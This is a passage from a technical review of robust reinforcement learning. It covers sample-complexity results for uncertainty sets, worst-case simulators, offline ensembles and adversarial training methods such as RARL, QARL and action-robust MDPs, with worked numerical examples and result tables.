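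For total variation, robust learning never needs more samples than ordinary learning, up to these factors, because the adversary limits how much the values of states can differ. In an ordinary MDP with $\gamma=0.99$, the values of two states can differ by almost 100. An adversary with radius 0.1 can send the agent from any state to the worst state with probability at least 0.1 at every step. Starting in a good state then gives little advantage after about ten steps, and robust values can differ by at most 9.2. When all the next states have similar values, errors in their estimated probabilities affect the value estimates less. Robust learning can therefore need fewer samples because its objective is easier to learn, but this doesn't mean that the same data would produce a better policy for the nominal model.

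A chi-square adversary makes small estimation errors larger. With radius 1, it can raise an accident's probability from a nominal 0.001 to 0.033, or from a nominal 0.002 to 0.047. A difference of 0.001 between two estimates becomes 0.014, so the learner has to estimate the probabilities of rare events much more precisely. A total variation adversary adds the same amount to both probabilities and leaves the difference at 0.001.

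KL sets have a similar problem, and their theory took longer to settle. Early upper bounds on the number of samples needed contained a factor of $e^{1/(1-\gamma)}$, which is $e^{100}$ for $\gamma=0.99$. Others grew without limit as the radius shrank, even though a robust problem with radius zero is an ordinary one. Several other bounds do not grow this way, but Wang and colleagues were the first to show that the number of samples needed falls to that of ordinary learning when the radius is small enough. Their upper and lower bounds still differ for some intermediate radii.

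Learning becomes easy again when the KL set is very large. Once the radius reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero transition probability, the adversary can always pick the worst next state that the nominal model allows. The learner then only needs to know which next states are possible, and about $SA/p_{\min}$ samples are enough, regardless of the target accuracy. With $p_{\min}=0.01$, this happens at a radius of 4.6. Few designers would want the resulting policy, because it is optimized as if every possible accident were certain to happen.

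These results use discounted returns. In *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Yang, Chen and Chi (2026) study the long-run average reward per step under total variation sets, and find that robustness can require extra samples. Their bounds depend on the span, which measures how much the starting state affects the total reward, apart from the long-run average. The span is $H_0$ for the nominal problem and $H_\sigma$ for the robust one. For target errors larger than about $\sigma H_0$, the number of samples needed is proportional to $\min(H_0,H_\sigma)$. For smaller errors, it is proportional to $\min(H_0,H_\sigma)+\sigma H_\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=0.01$, $H_0=10$ and $H_\sigma=100$, this factor rises from 10 to 110 when the target error falls below about 0.1. For errors above that level, a learner can ignore the adversary and solve the nominal problem, because the worst model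 can't reduce the best average reward by more than $\sigma H_0$.

All these algorithms except the single-run Q-learning methods need a simulator that the learner can query at any state and action. *ORVIT* (2025) presents an algorithm that learns by acting in the nominal environment instead. For chi-square sets, the number of samples it needs grows with the radius in the same way as in the simulator-based results.

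### Taking the worst of several simulators

A walking robot has too many states for a table of values. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, replaced the uncertainty set with three simulators that differ in one physical property, such as the length of a pole that the agent has to balance. The agent acts only in the nominal simulator. For each state and action it has visited, all three simulators compute a next state $s'_i$, and the critic, the network that estimates action values, trains toward

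$$y=r+\gamma\min_{i\in\{1,2,3\}}Q(s'_i,a'_i),$$

where $a'_i$ is the policy's action in $s'_i$. The rest of the algorithm stays the same. Because the minimum is taken separately at each step, the agent in effect prepares for a pole that can change length while it is balancing.

The team tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, with physical changes that the agents had not met in training. The robust agent did better than the ordinary one on all nine. A milder version, which averaged over the three simulators instead of taking the minimum, beat the ordinary agent on eight tasks but did not outperform the robust one. To check whether the robust agent's advantage came from seeing more data, the researchers trained the ordinary agent for three times as many episodes on two of the tasks, but this did not help. Training an ordinary agent across the same three simulators, as in domain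 randomization, also gave clearly worse results than the robust agent on those two tasks.

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) returns to the KL formula. Its method, RAPO, uses a collection of simulators with different physical parameters. At each step, RAPO samples several possible next states from the collection and computes the critic's target with the dual formula. A small network predicts $1/\lambda$, and a numerical search corrects the prediction to fit the KL budget. RAPO also changes how often it uses each simulator, giving simulator $k$ a weight proportional to $\rho_k e^{-\beta h_k}$. Here $\rho_k$ is the simulator's original weight, $h_k$ is the average value of the states it leads to, and a second KL budget determines $\beta$. Simulators in which the policy does badly therefore appear more often.

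In one experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to move a load hanging from a cable along a set path. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The harder test used a 0.5 kg load and a 1 m cable, and doubled the range of the random forces.

| Method | Error in training conditions (cm) | Error in harder test (cm) | Crashes in harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
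| PPO with domain randomization | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| EPOpt (trains on the worst outcomes) | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| RARL (trains against an opponent) | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

RAPO lost almost no performance in training conditions, and its error in the harder test was about two thirds of the next-best method's. The errors count only flights that did not crash, which favors the methods that crashed often. The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath report rates of 12 and 16 percent and say they are based on 20 episodes, but neither percentage of 20 is a whole number. RAPO needs more computation per step than PPO.

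RAPO's KL guarantee does not cover its experimental success with the heavier load. The KL formula can only change the weights of next states that some simulator in the collection produces, and none of those simulators had a load as heavy as the one in the test.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded transitions. A common approach is to train a neural network to predict the next state and use it as a simulator. However, the policy may learn to favor actions that look good only because the network mispredicts their results.

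For small problems, the earlier sample bounds carry over if the data cover every state-action pair. Shi, Li and colleagues show that the number of pairs, $SA$, is then replaced by $1/\mu_{\min}$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the share of the data that comes from the rarest pair. If that pair accounts for one record in 100,000, the bound requires as much data as it would for a problem with 100,000 pairs.

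Methods for larger problems usually use an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data. The networks tend to disagree more where data are scarce, which widens the uncertainty set there. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, use the ensemble member that gives the lowest target for each state and action. Their method, RRPI, also penalizes each new policy for moving far from the previous one, which keeps training stable. They prove that, with exact calculations, no update lowers the worst-case return.

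Lin and colleagues tested RRPI on 18 datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. RRPI averaged 89.1, compared with 88.2 for PMDB, an earlier method that optimizes for a pessimistic percentile instead of the worst case. The lead depends on one dataset, Walker medium-replay, where RRPI scored 96.4 and PMDB 79.9. On HalfCheetah, PMDB did better on five of the six datasets.

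The comparison within RRPI is more informative. Replacing the worst ensemble member with a random one lowered scores on all 18 datasets, by a median of about 10 percent, and made them vary more between training runs. Using the worst member therefore helps against errors in the learned model. The benchmark scores don't show whether it also helps when the dynamics change, because the agents were tested under the same dynamics that produced the data.

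Other recent methods assign probabilities to the models in the ensemble. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) trains 100 models, gives them equal weight at first and then reweights them. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) also treats the dynamics as a random quantity and builds this uncertainty into the training objective.

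### Choosing the radius

The right radius depends on which error it is supposed to cover. If the recorded data come from the real system, the main error is statistical and shrinks as data accumulate. For example, the 95 percent margin around action A's estimated success rate is roughly ±0.1 with about 60 recorded attempts and ±0.01 with 6,000. A radius that covers the difference between a simulator and the real world should not shrink as simulated data accumulate, because more simulated steps don't make the simulator more realistic. The results above on the number of samples needed take the radius as given and do not cover how to choose it.

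The worst-case guarantee assumes that the radius bounds the model error, as *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) makes explicit. Researchers can ensure this in tests where they know the true model. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026), for example, sets the true slip probability and chooses a radius large enough to include it. Outside such tests, designers mostly rely on judgment. Mankowitz and colleagues picked their three simulators by hand, and Kim and Sreenath treat the KL budget as a setting that trades ordinary performance for robustness. Kim and Sreenath also show that the gap between a policy's nominal and worst-case values grows at most with the square root of the budget. Action A fits this pattern, since lowering its value by 1 takes a budget of 0.028 and lowering it by 2 takes 0.105, almost four times as much.

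Using an ensemble removes the need to set a radius explicitly, but the ensemble can still cover too narrow a range of dynamics if all its members make the same mistake. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses an ensemble instead of a fixed radius and acknowledges that its guarantee requires small prediction errors, which are hard to achieve with limited data.

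When the true model lies outside the set, the guarantee no longer holds, and the shortfall can be large because errors accumulate over many steps. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step until it falls, with $\gamma=0.99$. If the set allows at most a 1 percent chance of falling at each step, the guaranteed expected return is about 50. If the true chance is 5 percent, the expected return is about 17.

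Robust training can still help when the dynamics fall outside the uncertainty set. Mankowitz and colleagues trained agents to swing up pendulums with lengths of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 m, then tested them at 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 m. The robust agent did better than the ordinary one at the test lengths, and it improved further when the researchers replaced the longest training pendulum with one closer to those lengths. RAPO had similar results on a simulated walker. It trained on parameters within 20 percent of normal, and its returns declined only modestly when mass, friction or motor strength differed from normal by up to 50 percent, while ordinary PPO's returns collapsed.

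## Training against an opponent that applies destabilizing forces

The methods above that compare several simulators need a designer to decide in advance which physical parameters might be wrong, but a real robot can differ from its simulator in more ways than a designer can list. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) instead trains the agent alongside an adversary, a second learner that applies forces to the robot's body to make it fail.

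### Modelling error as an extra force

The idea comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control engineering that designs controllers for the worst possible disturbance. Suppose a simulated robot has a mass of 10 kg and the real one has a mass of 12 kg. A forward force of 24 newtons accelerates the real robot at 2 m/s² and the simulated one at 2.4 m/s². Pushing the simulated robot backwards with a force of 4 newtons would reduce its acceleration to 2 m/s², so the modelling error has the same effect on the motion as a 4-newton push. Extra friction similarly acts like a force at the contact points opposing the motion. A controller that copes with all disturbance forces up to some size also copes with any modelling error whose effects those forces can reproduce.

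H-infinity control compares the size of a disturbance with the size of its effect. If $w_t$ is the disturbance and $z_t$ combines the resulting deviation with the control effort, the controller should guarantee

$$\sum_t |z_t|^2\;\le\;\gamma^2\sum_t |w_t|^2$$

for every disturbance, with $\gamma$ as small as possible (here $\gamma$ is not the discount factor). This amounts to a game in which the adversary tries to maximize $\sum_t(|z_t|^2-\gamma^2|w_t|^2)$ and the controller tries to minimize it. The second term charges the adversary for the force it uses.

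Morimoto and Doya brought this game into reinforcement learning in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2000; journal version 2005). Their algorithm learned the worst disturbance and the best response to it while controlling a pendulum. When the problem was linear, the learned policy matched the solution from H-infinity theory. In the harder task of swinging the pendulum up, the controller handled changes in weight and friction that a standard reinforcement learning controller could not.

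### How RARL works

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to neural networks and more complicated bodies. At each step, the agent and the adversary observe the same state and act at the same time. The agent chooses a motor command $a_t$ and the adversary chooses a force $f_t$. The agent receives the reward $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$, which makes the game zero-sum:

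$$\max_{\mu}\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t,f_t)\Bigr],\qquad a_t\sim\mu(\cdot\mid s_t),\quad f_t\sim\nu(\cdot\mid s_t).$$

The adversary pays nothing for the force it uses, but the force has a fixed upper limit. Solving such a game exactly is impractical for continuous actions, so RARL alternates between the players:

1. Start with random policies for both.
2. Hold the adversary's policy fixed and improve the agent against it for a set number of updates.
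3. Hold the agent's policy fixed and improve the adversary for a set number of updates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training ends.

The designer chooses where the adversary can apply force, and can target the robot's weak points. The adversary may also be able to do things the agent can't, such as suddenly change the friction.

The limit on the opponent's force sets the difficulty of training. With a limit of zero, RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning. A higher limit makes the agent train on worse outcomes, which Pinto and colleagues relate to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. If the limit is too high, training becomes unstable.

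The adversaries learned to apply forces that make physical sense. When a cart was moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling, and could run out of track. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have steadied the pole by slowing down.

### The first results

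Pinto and colleagues used five MuJoCo tasks, including InvertedPendulum, where a cart balances a pole, and Swimmer, where a three-part body moves through a thick fluid. For each task they trained 50 policies from different random starts. The baseline was trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that limits how far each update can change the policy. RARL also used TRPO to train both players. The table gives the nominal return of the best policy from each method.

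| Task | Where the adversary pushes | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Center of the pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | Center of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

RARL's best policy scored 7 to 8 percent higher on two tasks and about 1 percent lower on two others. The best of 50 runs is a poor guide to a typical run, but RARL also had the higher average across runs on every task except InvertedPendulum, where the two methods performed about equally. Training for the worst case therefore reduced ordinary performance little or not at all on these tasks.

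To test robustness, the team froze each agent and trained a new adversary against it. RARL agents did better than TRPO agents, although the new adversaries resembled those from training. The team also varied the friction and the mass of the torso or pole. When friction differed from its training value, the TRPO agents' returns fell sharply, while the RARL agents' returns fell less. Changes in mass gave similar results. Hopper's adversary pushes only on the foot, so it cannot exactly reproduce the effect of a heavier torso. The agent was therefore somewhat robust to disturbances beyond those it had trained on.

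### Learning to beat a single opponent

An agent can learn to counter one adversary without becoming robust to others. For example, suppose a robot is walking east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall when the wind stops. The adversary's best reply is to switch to a south wind. The robot then learns to lean south, the adversary switches back, and the cycle repeats. The same thing happens in rock-paper-scissors when both players always counter the opponent's last move.

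To learn to walk carefully enough for a strong, steady wind from either side, the robot needs to train against an adversary that could produce either one. Standard random policies can't do this because they draw each force from a bell curve around a single average, so the wind either comes mainly from one side or fluctuates and cancels out over time. The adversary needs to choose randomly between two different policies instead.

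The wind example comes from *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* by Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), who also tested for the problem directly. They trained agents from several random starts, each against its own adversary, and then swapped the adversaries. Each agent scored well against its own adversary but very badly against those from other runs. Agents that had each trained against three adversaries generally held up against the adversaries from every run. The single-adversary agents had looked robust at the end of training only because they had not faced any other adversary.

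RAP picks one adversary at random for each episode. The agent learns from all episodes, while each adversary learns only from the episodes it takes part in. The adversaries start from different random networks, and RAP does nothing else to keep them different. If the agent becomes good at countering one kind of push, another adversary can gain by pushing differently.

These adversaries added their own commands to the agent's motor commands instead of pushing on the body. The table shows average returns over ten random starts in eight modified simulators, where individual body parts had unusually high or low friction.

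| Task | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Using three adversaries instead of one raised the return by 75 percent on Hopper but by only 2 percent on Ant. In a separate test that varied the torso's mass and the overall friction, a single adversary lowered Hopper's return from 1,182 to 1,094, while three raised it to 2,039. Pinto and colleagues had found clear gains from a single adversary on Hopper. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the RARL adversary pushes at carefully chosen points.

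Adding adversaries does not always help. In the changed simulators, Hopper's return rose as the population grew to three adversaries, then generally declined. Total training stayed the same, so each adversary in a larger population got less training, but the team did not establish that this caused the decline. It is also unclear why populations work. They may approximate the random mixture of policies that the wind example calls for, or they may make it more likely that at least one adversary is strong.

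### Instability in a linear system

Alternating training can fail even without neural networks or sampling errors. In 2020, Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied linear-quadratic problems, in which the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic. One of their examples has a single state variable, the deviation $x$ from a target:

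$$x_{t+1}=2.7\,x_t-0.45\,u_t-0.15\,w_t.$$

The agent chooses the control $u$ and the adversary chooses the disturbance $w$. The cost at each step is $x^2+u^2-2.0736\,w^2$, which the agent minimizes and the adversary maximizes. As in H-infinity control, the adversary pays for its disturbances. Both players respond in proportion to the deviation, with $u=-Kx$ and $w=-Lx$, so each step multiplies the deviation by

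$$2.7+0.45K+0.15L.$$

The system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. At the equilibrium of the game, $K$ is about −5.50, $L$ is about 0.88, and the factor is 0.36.

Training can become unstable even from a reasonable starting controller. With $K=-4.6$ and no disturbance, the factor is 0.63, so the deviation shrinks by 37 percent per step. When the adversary trains against this controller, $L$ rises toward 2.47, where the factor reaches 1 and the deviation no longer shrinks. The damage from the disturbances exceeds the adversary's penalty for applying them, so the total cost has no upper limit. Beyond $L=2.47$, the system is unstable and training cannot continue.

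Training can fail even when the starting controller withstands the worst disturbance. For example, the adversary's best reply to $K=-6.6$ is $L=-2.56$. If the adversary keeps this policy while the agent trains for a long time, the agent can exploit the penalty on disturbances. A larger deviation makes the adversary use larger disturbances, and the penalty for these is subtracted from the agent's total cost. The agent therefore learns to keep the deviation large, and $K$ moves toward −2.92, where the deviation stops shrinking. Without the adversary, a controller with $K=-2.92$ would let the deviation grow by 38 percent per step.

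Zhang and colleagues fix the method by changing the order of the updates. After each small step by the agent, the adversary trains until it finds its best reply, and only then does the agent step again. They prove that if the first controller withstands the worst disturbance and the steps are small enough, every later controller withstands it too, and training converges to the equilibrium. This proof assumes exact gradients. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues later proved a similar result for learning from sampled runs of fixed length, including a bound on the number of samples, in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (2021). Both proofs are for linear systems and don't extend to neural networks that control walking robots.

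### Adversaries that make the task impossible

A zero-sum game encourages attacks that are too strong for the agent to learn from, because the adversary gains most by making success impossible. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, observed this in simulations of a car that had to keep or change lanes on an otherwise empty road. The adversary could alter acceleration and steering by up to 20 percent of their maximum values. They compared an ordinary TRPO agent with agents trained by RARL and by fictitious self-play, in which each player trains against the average of the opponent's past behavior instead of its latest policy.

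Most of the adversarially trained agents drove less efficiently and left the road more often than the ordinary agent. In zero-sum training, some agents became too cautious, and some never recovered from early failures. The adversary also tended to use the largest disturbance all the time, so the agent learned to handle that disturbance and did poorly with others.

Ma and colleagues then gave the adversary a bonus for keeping its disturbances below the maximum. Against a weak agent, the adversary can cause failures with small disturbances and still collect the bonus. As the agent improves, the adversary has to give up some of the bonus to do damage. An agent trained with both the bonus and fictitious self-play never left the road in tests with heavy-tailed random disturbances or with a newly trained adversary. It was also safer than the ordinary agent, though slightly less efficient, when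 the steering responded more slowly or the distance between the axles changed. RARL with only the bonus did poorly, and so did fictitious self-play without the bonus, so this task needed both changes.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, deal with impossible tasks by training a third player, called the oracle. It practices in the environment that the adversary creates, to show what return is still possible there. The adversary maximizes

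$$\alpha\,(-\text{agent's return})+(1-\alpha)\,(\text{oracle's return}).$$

Suppose a car has to merge onto a highway. If the adversary blocks the lane, both the agent and the oracle earn −10. If it leaves a narrow gap, the agent earns −8 and the oracle, which has learned to use the gap, earns 5. A zero-sum adversary blocks the lane. With $\alpha=0.5$, the adversary scores 0 for blocking the lane and 6.5 for leaving the gap, so it leaves the gap. Once the agent learns to use the gap too, the adversary has to find another situation that the oracle can handle and the agent can't.

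The method also changes how the agent learns. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds. Here the agent is the leader, and its update takes into account how the adversary will respond. If $\theta$ stands for the agent's parameters and $\psi=r^*(\theta)$ for the adversary's best reply, the agent follows the total derivative

$$\frac{d f}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}+\frac{d r^*}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\psi},$$

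where $f$ is the agent's expected return. Ordinary alternating training uses only the first term. Computing the second requires a matrix of second derivatives, which has 100 million entries for a network with 10,000 parameters, so the method is hard to scale without approximations.

In a simulated version of the merging task, the zero-sum adversary learned to block the lane within about 20 training iterations. The agent's return then stayed at the lowest possible value, and its car drove to the end of the ramp and crashed. With the Stackelberg method and $\alpha=0.5$, the agent learned to merge and then immediately move to the far lane, away from the other car. When the researchers varied how aggressively the other car drove, this agent also did much better than both the zero-sum agent and an agent trained without an adversary.

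In a second task, the agent had to control a lander despite delayed commands. Values of 0.4 and 0.5 for $\alpha$ worked best, while 0.6 and 1 made the agent too cautious and 0 left it fragile. The adversary could delay commands by up to ten steps in training, but the method's advantage appeared mainly at delays of three steps or fewer. All methods had low returns at delays above four steps.

### Adjusting the adversary during training

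A curriculum starts with an easy version of the problem and makes it harder as the agent improves. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, control how well the adversary chooses its forces instead of how hard it can push. Their method, QARL, gives each force $f$ a probability proportional to

$$e^{-Q(s,f)/\tau},$$

where $Q(s,f)$ is the return the agent can still expect and $\tau$ is called the temperature. Suppose one push leaves the agent with 90 and another with 100. The adversary picks the more harmful push 52 percent of the time at a temperature of 100, 73 percent at 10, and almost always at 1. Training starts with a high temperature, where the adversary pushes almost at random. QARL lowers the temperature as fast as it can while keeping the agent's expected return above a set threshold.

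The team compared QARL with other methods on 15 MuJoCo tasks. All used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards the policy for staying somewhat random. CAT raises the adversary's force on a fixed schedule, and MixedNE-LD adds noise to the updates to help training escape poor solutions. The force curriculum uses QARL's automatic schedule but applies it to the force limit. The table shows average changes relative to SAC without an adversary. For the first column, the researchers froze each adversarially trained agent and trained a new adversary against it. For the second, they removed the adversary and changed properties such as mass and friction.

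| Method | Performance at the end of training | Return under changed physics |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The force curriculum did worse than SAC in both tests, so gradually increasing the difficulty is not enough by itself. In another task, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze with a side wind. The QARL agent learned to anchor itself with one leg and walk with the others, and could withstand wind four times as strong as in training. The RARL agent did not learn to reach the goal.

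A single setting for the whole environment can still be too hard in some places and too easy in others. A push that is harmless on open ground can make a narrow bridge impossible to cross. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) therefore sets the strength separately in each situation. An attack is allowed only if a policy adapted to it could still achieve

$$Q_{\text{attacked}}\;\ge\;Q_{\text{worst}}+c\,(Q_{\text{nominal}}-Q_{\text{worst}}),$$

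where $c$ is a fraction chosen by the designer. If the best achievable return is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, $c=0.6$ requires every attack to leave at least 68 within reach. A neural network estimates the return for different strengths, and this estimate guides the choice of strength.

On HalfCheetah, the best fraction was 0.6. The agent trained at that fraction did better, with and without attacks, than agents trained with constant or random attack strengths. Agents trained at one constant strength did well mainly at that strength. These experiments perturbed only the observations. The evidence for altered dynamics comes from a small grid world, where an ordinary robust planner was too cautious to go to the goal but a planner with $c=0.3$ reached it. The method has not yet been shown to improve training against physical forces.

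Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, published in September, use a simpler signal of danger. Their method, RACER, gives the adversary the reward

$$r_{\text{adv}}=-(r_{\text{agent}}+R(s)),$$

where $R(s)$ is positive when the agent is already close to failure, for example because a walker's torso is too low. The adversary then gains less from attacking a robot that is about to fall. In a test on a simulated walker, this led to higher returns than ignoring the risk. Encouraging the adversary to attack harder in risky states made training unstable.

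RACER also changes how the agent estimates returns. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate returns. Under attack, the two estimates can differ widely. If they are 60 and 100, SAC uses 60, which may be much too low. RACER penalizes the squared difference between the estimates, scaled to the size of the returns in the task.

The table gives average returns and standard deviations over five random starts, with each agent facing a new adversary trained against it.

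| Task | RARL | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper-Stand | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest average on all four tasks, but its lead over the next-best method in the table is always smaller than RACER's standard deviation. QARL clearly beat RARL in QARL's own evaluation but is slightly behind RARL on two of the four tasks here. The effect of the critic penalty is also uncertain. In tests with changed physics, every task had higher average returns with penalty weights of 0.01 and 0.0001 than with no penalty, but lower ones with a weight of 0.001. With only five runs per setting, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

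## Robustness to wrongly executed actions

In RARL the adversary pushes on the robot's body, so the designer has to choose where it can push and needs a simulator that can apply the forces. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) instead lets the adversary interfere with the agent's commands. The designer only has to choose a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which sets the adversary's influence, rather than specify an uncertainty set.

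### Replaced and blended actions

In a probabilistic action-robust MDP (PR-MDP), the adversary takes over with probability $\alpha$ at each step, and the robot executes the adversary's action $\bar a$ instead of the agent's action $a$. In a noisy action-robust MDP (NR-MDP), the robot always executes a blend of the two:

$$(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a.$$

Suppose motor commands range from −1 to 1, the agent chooses 0.8, the adversary chooses −1, and $\alpha=0.1$. In the PR-MDP, the robot executes 0.8 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. In the NR-MDP, it executes 0.62 every time.

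A PR-MDP therefore resembles a robot that someone shoves rarely but sometimes hard. An NR-MDP resembles a robot under a constant force, such as the drag of extra mass. In the earlier example, 24 newtons accelerated a 12 kg robot only as much as 20 newtons would accelerate a 10 kg one. If the motor can produce at most 24 newtons in either direction, an NR-MDP adversary with $\alpha=1/12$ can cause the same loss by always commanding full reverse, which reduces the agent's full forward force from 24 newtons to 20.

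*Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) points out that an NR-MDP covers only changes in dynamics that a change of action could reproduce, so it excludes RARL's external forces.

### Why the robust agent avoids the cliff

In a PR-MDP, the best achievable value of a state is

$$V(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a)+\alpha\min_b Q(s,b),$$

where $Q$ already takes later interference into account. Suppose a robot can take one of two routes. The route along a cliff edge is worth 10 if the agent acts there and −100 if the adversary does. The safer route is worth 8 and 0. With $\alpha=0.1$, the values are

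$$0.9\times10+0.1\times(-100)=-1\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9\times8+0.1\times0=7.2.$$

An ordinary agent compares 10 with 8 and walks along the cliff. The robust agent takes the safer route, as it would for any $\alpha$ above about 0.02.

Once the robot is at the edge, the agent can't make a takeover less likely or less harmful, so it picks the action with the highest value. It exercises caution earlier, by avoiding states where a single wrong action would be disastrous. In an NR-MDP, the agent can also compensate within a step. If it wants the robot to execute 0.5 and expects the adversary to choose −1, it can command 0.67.

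### When the agent needs to randomize

The maximum and minimum in the PR-MDP equation are separate, so the agent's best action in a state does not depend on what the adversary would do there. The agent gains nothing by randomizing, so a deterministic policy is optimal. Tessler and colleagues also prove strong duality, so the optimal return is the same whether the agent or the adversary commits to a policy first.

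The PR-MDP is also a special case of a robust MDP. After action $a$, the next-state distribution is $(1-\alpha)P(\cdot\mid s,a)+\alpha P(\cdot\mid s,\bar a)$, and the reward is mixed in the same way. The models the adversary can create form a convex, rectangular uncertainty set. Unlike a total variation set, it contains no transitions that are impossible under every available action.

If the model is known, a method called policy iteration finds the solution by repeating two steps:

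1. Find the agent's best policy against the current adversary, which is an ordinary MDP problem.
2. In each state, switch the adversary to the action with the lowest value.

Each round multiplies the largest error in the values by at most $\gamma$. In a softer version, the adversary moves only a fraction $\eta$ of the way to its new policy, and the factor becomes $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\eta=0.1$, this is 0.999, so guaranteeing the same accuracy takes about ten times as many rounds. Tessler and colleagues expect the softer version to be less sensitive to estimation errors.

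In an NR-MDP, the most harmful interference can depend on the agent's action, so the agent may need to randomize. One example has a single state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. With $\alpha=0.1$, if the agent always plays 1, the adversary always plays −1, so the executed action is 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. If the agent instead chooses 1 or −1 with equal probability, the adversary can't tell which way to push, so its best choice is 0 and the reward is 0.81. The second step of policy iteration also becomes harder, because it requires solving a small game in each state.

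### Learning a PR-MDP from samples

*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu et al., 2023) studies how much experience an agent needs when it doesn't know the model. Its algorithm, ARRLC, keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every action value. During training, the agent picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate, and with probability $\alpha$ a simulated adversary replaces it with the one with the lowest pessimistic estimate. With high probability, the gap between the two estimates at the starting state bounds how far the current policy is from the best one.

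For small target errors $\varepsilon$, ARRLC needs on the order of

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode. Up to logarithmic factors, this is also the minimum for ordinary reinforcement learning, so this kind of robustness requires essentially no extra data. Some uncertainty sets for the dynamics, by contrast, can require a hundred times as much. A likely reason is that the learner can produce worst-case experience itself by executing the adversary's actions, whereas it can't sample from an unknown worst-case model.

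General algorithms for two-player games also solve the problem, but with larger bounds. With 10 actions and 100 steps per episode, two such algorithms have bounds 10 and 10,000 times as large as ARRLC's. Liu and colleagues give a simpler version of their method that does not store a model, but its bound contains $H^5$ instead of $H^3$.

Experiments tested ARRLC on a task in which a cart balances a pole, and on a grid with a cliff along one edge, where each move gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. In the tests, random actions or a fixed harmful action sometimes replaced the agent's choice. ARRLC generally received much more reward than a similar algorithm without robust training.

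### AR-DDPG

For continuous control with neural networks, Tessler and colleagues adapted DDPG. Action-robust DDPG (AR-DDPG) trains an actor $\mu$ for the agent, a second actor $\bar\mu$ for the adversary, and a critic that estimates the return when both influence the robot:

1. Execute an action. In the PR-MDP version, this is the adversary's action with probability $\alpha$ and the agent's otherwise. In the NR-MDP version, it is the blend. Exploration noise can be added to either.
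2. Store the transition in a memory of past experience.
3. Draw a batch from the memory. Adjust the agent to raise the critic's estimate, then train the critic.
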